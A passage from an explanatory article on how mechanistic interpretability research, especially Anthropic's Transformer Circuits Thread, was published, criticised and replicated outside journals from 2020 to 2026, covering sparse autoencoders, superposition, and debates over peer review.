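| New articles | Anyone could suggest one, and existing authors decided | Anthropic's team, with occasional outside co-authors |
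| Outside criticism | An open Slack channel and one signed comment | Comments on some papers from invited researchers and readers |

Salaries probably explain much of this staying power, since Distill's editors were volunteers while Anthropic paid people to do interpretability research. In April 2024, Anthropic had 17 people on its interpretability team and estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

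Unlike Distill, the new thread was not a neutral venue. The site has its own web address, as Distill's editors had recommended, but its feed describes the contents as "Anthropic's Interpretability Research". The front page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, but it gives outsiders no way to propose an article and advertises no public chat channel. This changed little about who wrote the articles, since OpenAI employees had written almost all of the original thread. Losing the channel mattered more, because its regulars had improved the original thread's drafts.

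### Notes for a lab meeting

In May 2023 the team began posting "Circuits Updates", collections of short notes on early results and on minor points it was unlikely to write up as a paper. It had posted 19 by the end of June 2026. In each, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Distill's editors had wanted threads to provide this kind of outlet for small findings.

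The January 2024 update described a project that had mostly failed. Anthropic's researchers had tried to explain very simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting this to be easier than explaining language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its features matched different ways of drawing each digit, but the team could not tell whether the digit network used these features or whether they were just clusters of similar images. The team eventually moved on to language models. A conference might well have rejected such an inconclusive result, but publishing it could save another group from unknowingly repeating the attempt.

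In the same update, the team recommended a technique called Ghost Grads. Some features in a sparse autoencoder never switch on, which wastes computing power, and the team reported that Ghost Grads revived them much better than its previous method. By April the team had changed how it trained autoencoders and stopped using Ghost Grads, because it had seen no improvement from the technique. It also added a note to the January page saying its views had changed. The correction was quick, but anyone who adopted the technique in the meantime may have wasted some effort.

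The updates also offer projects to outsiders, as the #circuits channel had. In January 2024, for example, the team suggested building a small network that demonstrably stores its features differently from how Anthropic's theory predicted. In April it described a new kind of autoencoder that it had tried only briefly, and suggested that others might investigate it. A newcomer who took up one of these ideas had to work more independently than in 2020, when the researchers were available in an open channel. Some updates summarise work by other groups, and the January issue included a digest of recent comments on the team's papers, because readers might otherwise miss comments that arrived long after publication.

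### Replications of the superposition paper

The team's September 2022 paper on superposition drew far more outside scrutiny than any article in the Distill thread. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons. This would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The team tested the idea on tiny artificial networks whose features it knew in advance.

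The team invited comments from researchers it had already discussed early results with, citing Distill's thread and its 2019 discussion as models. The page eventually carried ten comments, eight of them written entirely by non-authors. Six comments described replications of some of the paper's experiments, including work by Kshitij Sachan of the research organisation Redwood Research, Tom McGrath of DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI. These early replicators wrote their own code from the description in a draft, so they could not have copied a bug from Anthropic's code.

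One commenter, McGrath, solved one simple case exactly and found a type of solution that the team had not realised was possible. Another, Neel Nanda, described a test that could have refuted the related claim that networks represent features as directions. If the claim was right, a simple "linear" method should be able to detect the features. Other researchers had trained a network on moves from the board game Othello, and linear methods had failed to read the colours of the pieces from its activity. Olah suggested that the network might be using different features. Nanda found that it recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear method could read this, as the claim implied.

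This was much closer to the 2019 discussion than the single comment in the Circuits thread. But the team had picked many of the commenters, and none disputed the main results. The group was also close-knit. According to *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post from the time, Nanda had belonged to the Anthropic team that launched the site. Two other commenters, Wu and Adam Jermyn, later joined Anthropic. The experiments were unusually easy to repeat because the networks were so small.

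One comment helped start a new line of research. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture had used a sparse autoencoder to recover almost all the features in an artificial dataset, though their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* explains how other researchers rebuilt the artificial test and released their own version because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic also replicated the test. In October 2023 Anthropic published a long paper that used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a small transformer.

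### Back to the curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders also let researchers return to InceptionV1. The original thread had analysed the network mostly one neuron at a time, which works badly when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers that the thread's overview had covered.

The thread's researchers had tested curve detectors with artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, and had found that no neuron responded to curves at certain orientations. Gorton repeated the test on the autoencoder's features and found curve detectors for several of the missing orientations. The network could detect these curves, but each detector was spread over several neurons. Gorton also examined a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split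 it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on active features, this third feature became weaker, which suggests that it was partly a flaw of the method.

Gorton, who worked at Cellware Labs, called the paper a very early report and did not systematically test how common such cases were. But Gorton found features that had been missed in the network's best-studied family of neurons. This makes the Circuits team's estimate that it understood 80% of early-vision neurons less reassuring, because a list of neurons can leave out features. The paper covered only InceptionV1, so it did not replace the missing article comparing curve detectors across networks.

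Gorton's paper built on the thread's small articles. Voss and colleagues had shown that the curve neurons were concentrated in one branch of a layer, so Gorton saved computing power by training an autoencoder on that branch alone. Gorton also checked a copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a software library by Swee Kiat Lim, one of the thread's two outside authors. A small difference from the original network significantly changed the copy's behaviour, and Gorton submitted a correction. Olah gave feedback on the paper.

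### What researchers lost by avoiding journals

By this time many researchers were calling this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Olah had coined the term in the Circuits thread to distinguish the work from methods that highlight the pixels in an image that most affect a network's answer. The approach was new in image recognition, but when Olah's team moved to language models, an established academic community was already studying them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

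Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that mechanistic interpretability researchers and NLP researchers rarely met. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would help companies build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and later complained that it was reinventing their methods.

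One example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. Nanda's popular 2022 guide attributed the technique to a paper from that year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018, years before sparse autoencoders became popular with mechanistic researchers. A reviewer from NLP might have caught such omissions. Readers can catch them too, but only if the right specialists are reading. After the superposition paper came out, readers told the Anthropic team about related work it had missed, and the team added a section on it.

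Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued more broadly in 2023 that safety researchers had isolated themselves by using new names for problems that other researchers already studied, such as "superposition" for "entanglement". He also accused them of building arguments around convenient examples, including in the Circuits thread's opening article. That article had appeared in Distill, so self-publication cannot be the whole cause of this practice. Casper exempted the thread's work on curve detectors, which he considered thorough enough to leave little doubt.

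In May 2024 Casper wrote about Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. He praised the experiments but thought the team had oversold them, had not compared its method with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour, and had left out research on misleading interpretations. He wrote that peer review would normally reduce such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. Some readers replied that it was valuable to learn whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that outsiders could do many of the missing comparisons.

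This reply is only partly convincing. Outsiders could test sparse autoencoders on openly available models, but they could not repeat the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic had not released the model's weights. Replication after publication had worked for the superposition paper because anyone could build the networks it studied. Readers of research on a company's own models depend much more on the company's account, so independent review before publication would be more valuable for that research.

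Company publishing can also introduce a different kind of review. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team, by this account, were about appearances rather than scientific quality. This isn't evidence about Anthropic's papers, but it shows that researchers who publish without a journal may still need their employer's approval.

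The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, also restricts who can join. Researchers must first win the trust of existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough.

The best argument for self-publication is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before a conference starts. Informal publication can also speed up replication. On 25 October 2024, Anthropic posted a note on crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that can compare models. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, lists an open-source replication dated two days later, probably before a journal would have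 found reviewers.

### Closer ties in 2025 and 2026

The two communities had already begun to mix. Mechanistic researchers joined a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023 and held a workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Established NLP researchers spoke at mechanistic researchers' meetings. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine-learning conferences to NLP conferences, which had discouraged them with past restrictions on preprints. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) concluded that the clash had led to a productive dialogue in which both sides re-examined their methods.

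By 2025 the field had moved far enough that some of Anthropic's researchers co-wrote a peer-reviewed paper with Casper, one of their sharpest critics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from at least a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September, eight months after the preprint. The paper surveyed open questions, so it did not put Anthropic's main experiments through peer review.

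Anthropic continued to publish its own results on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In 2025 it posted 19 items, more than in any previous year. In the first half of 2026 it posted items including an interactive tool for studying parts of language models and a paper on how Claude represents emotions. The June update had only one note, by members of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They averaged the model's activity over each whole message in a conversation, instead of analysing one word or word fragment at a time, which left far fewer features to read. Anthropic reported that an AI judge preferred the new features 77% of the time as descriptions of a message, but that the standard ones were better for picking out a message from a set of ten (95% against 74%). The fellows used an openly available model and a public dataset, so others can repeat the work. Newcomers can still publish on the site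 this way, but through a company programme rather than an open channel.

Outsiders also kept testing Anthropic's methods. In March 2025 the company introduced circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a language model with a more understandable substitute and maps how the substitute's features combine to produce an answer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, built such a substitute and got accuracy consistent with Anthropic's. Goodfire then applied it to a task in which a model must complete a range of years with a later year. Academic researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism for this task, so Goodfire could compare its results with theirs.

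Anthropic itself published an example in August 2025 of how these substitutes can go wrong, and a forum post in February 2026 argued that the training method makes them more likely to learn circuits that differ from the original model's. Popular methods like this one get plenty of scrutiny without a journal, but there may be no volunteers to check a minor note by an unknown researcher.

Shared tools have partly replaced Distill as a neutral venue for interpretability researchers. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features and circuits of language models, announced collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in early 2026 and added new circuit-tracing tools that spring. Researchers at different institutions can use it to examine the same circuits, much as readers of the original thread could look up InceptionV1's neurons in OpenAI's Microscope.
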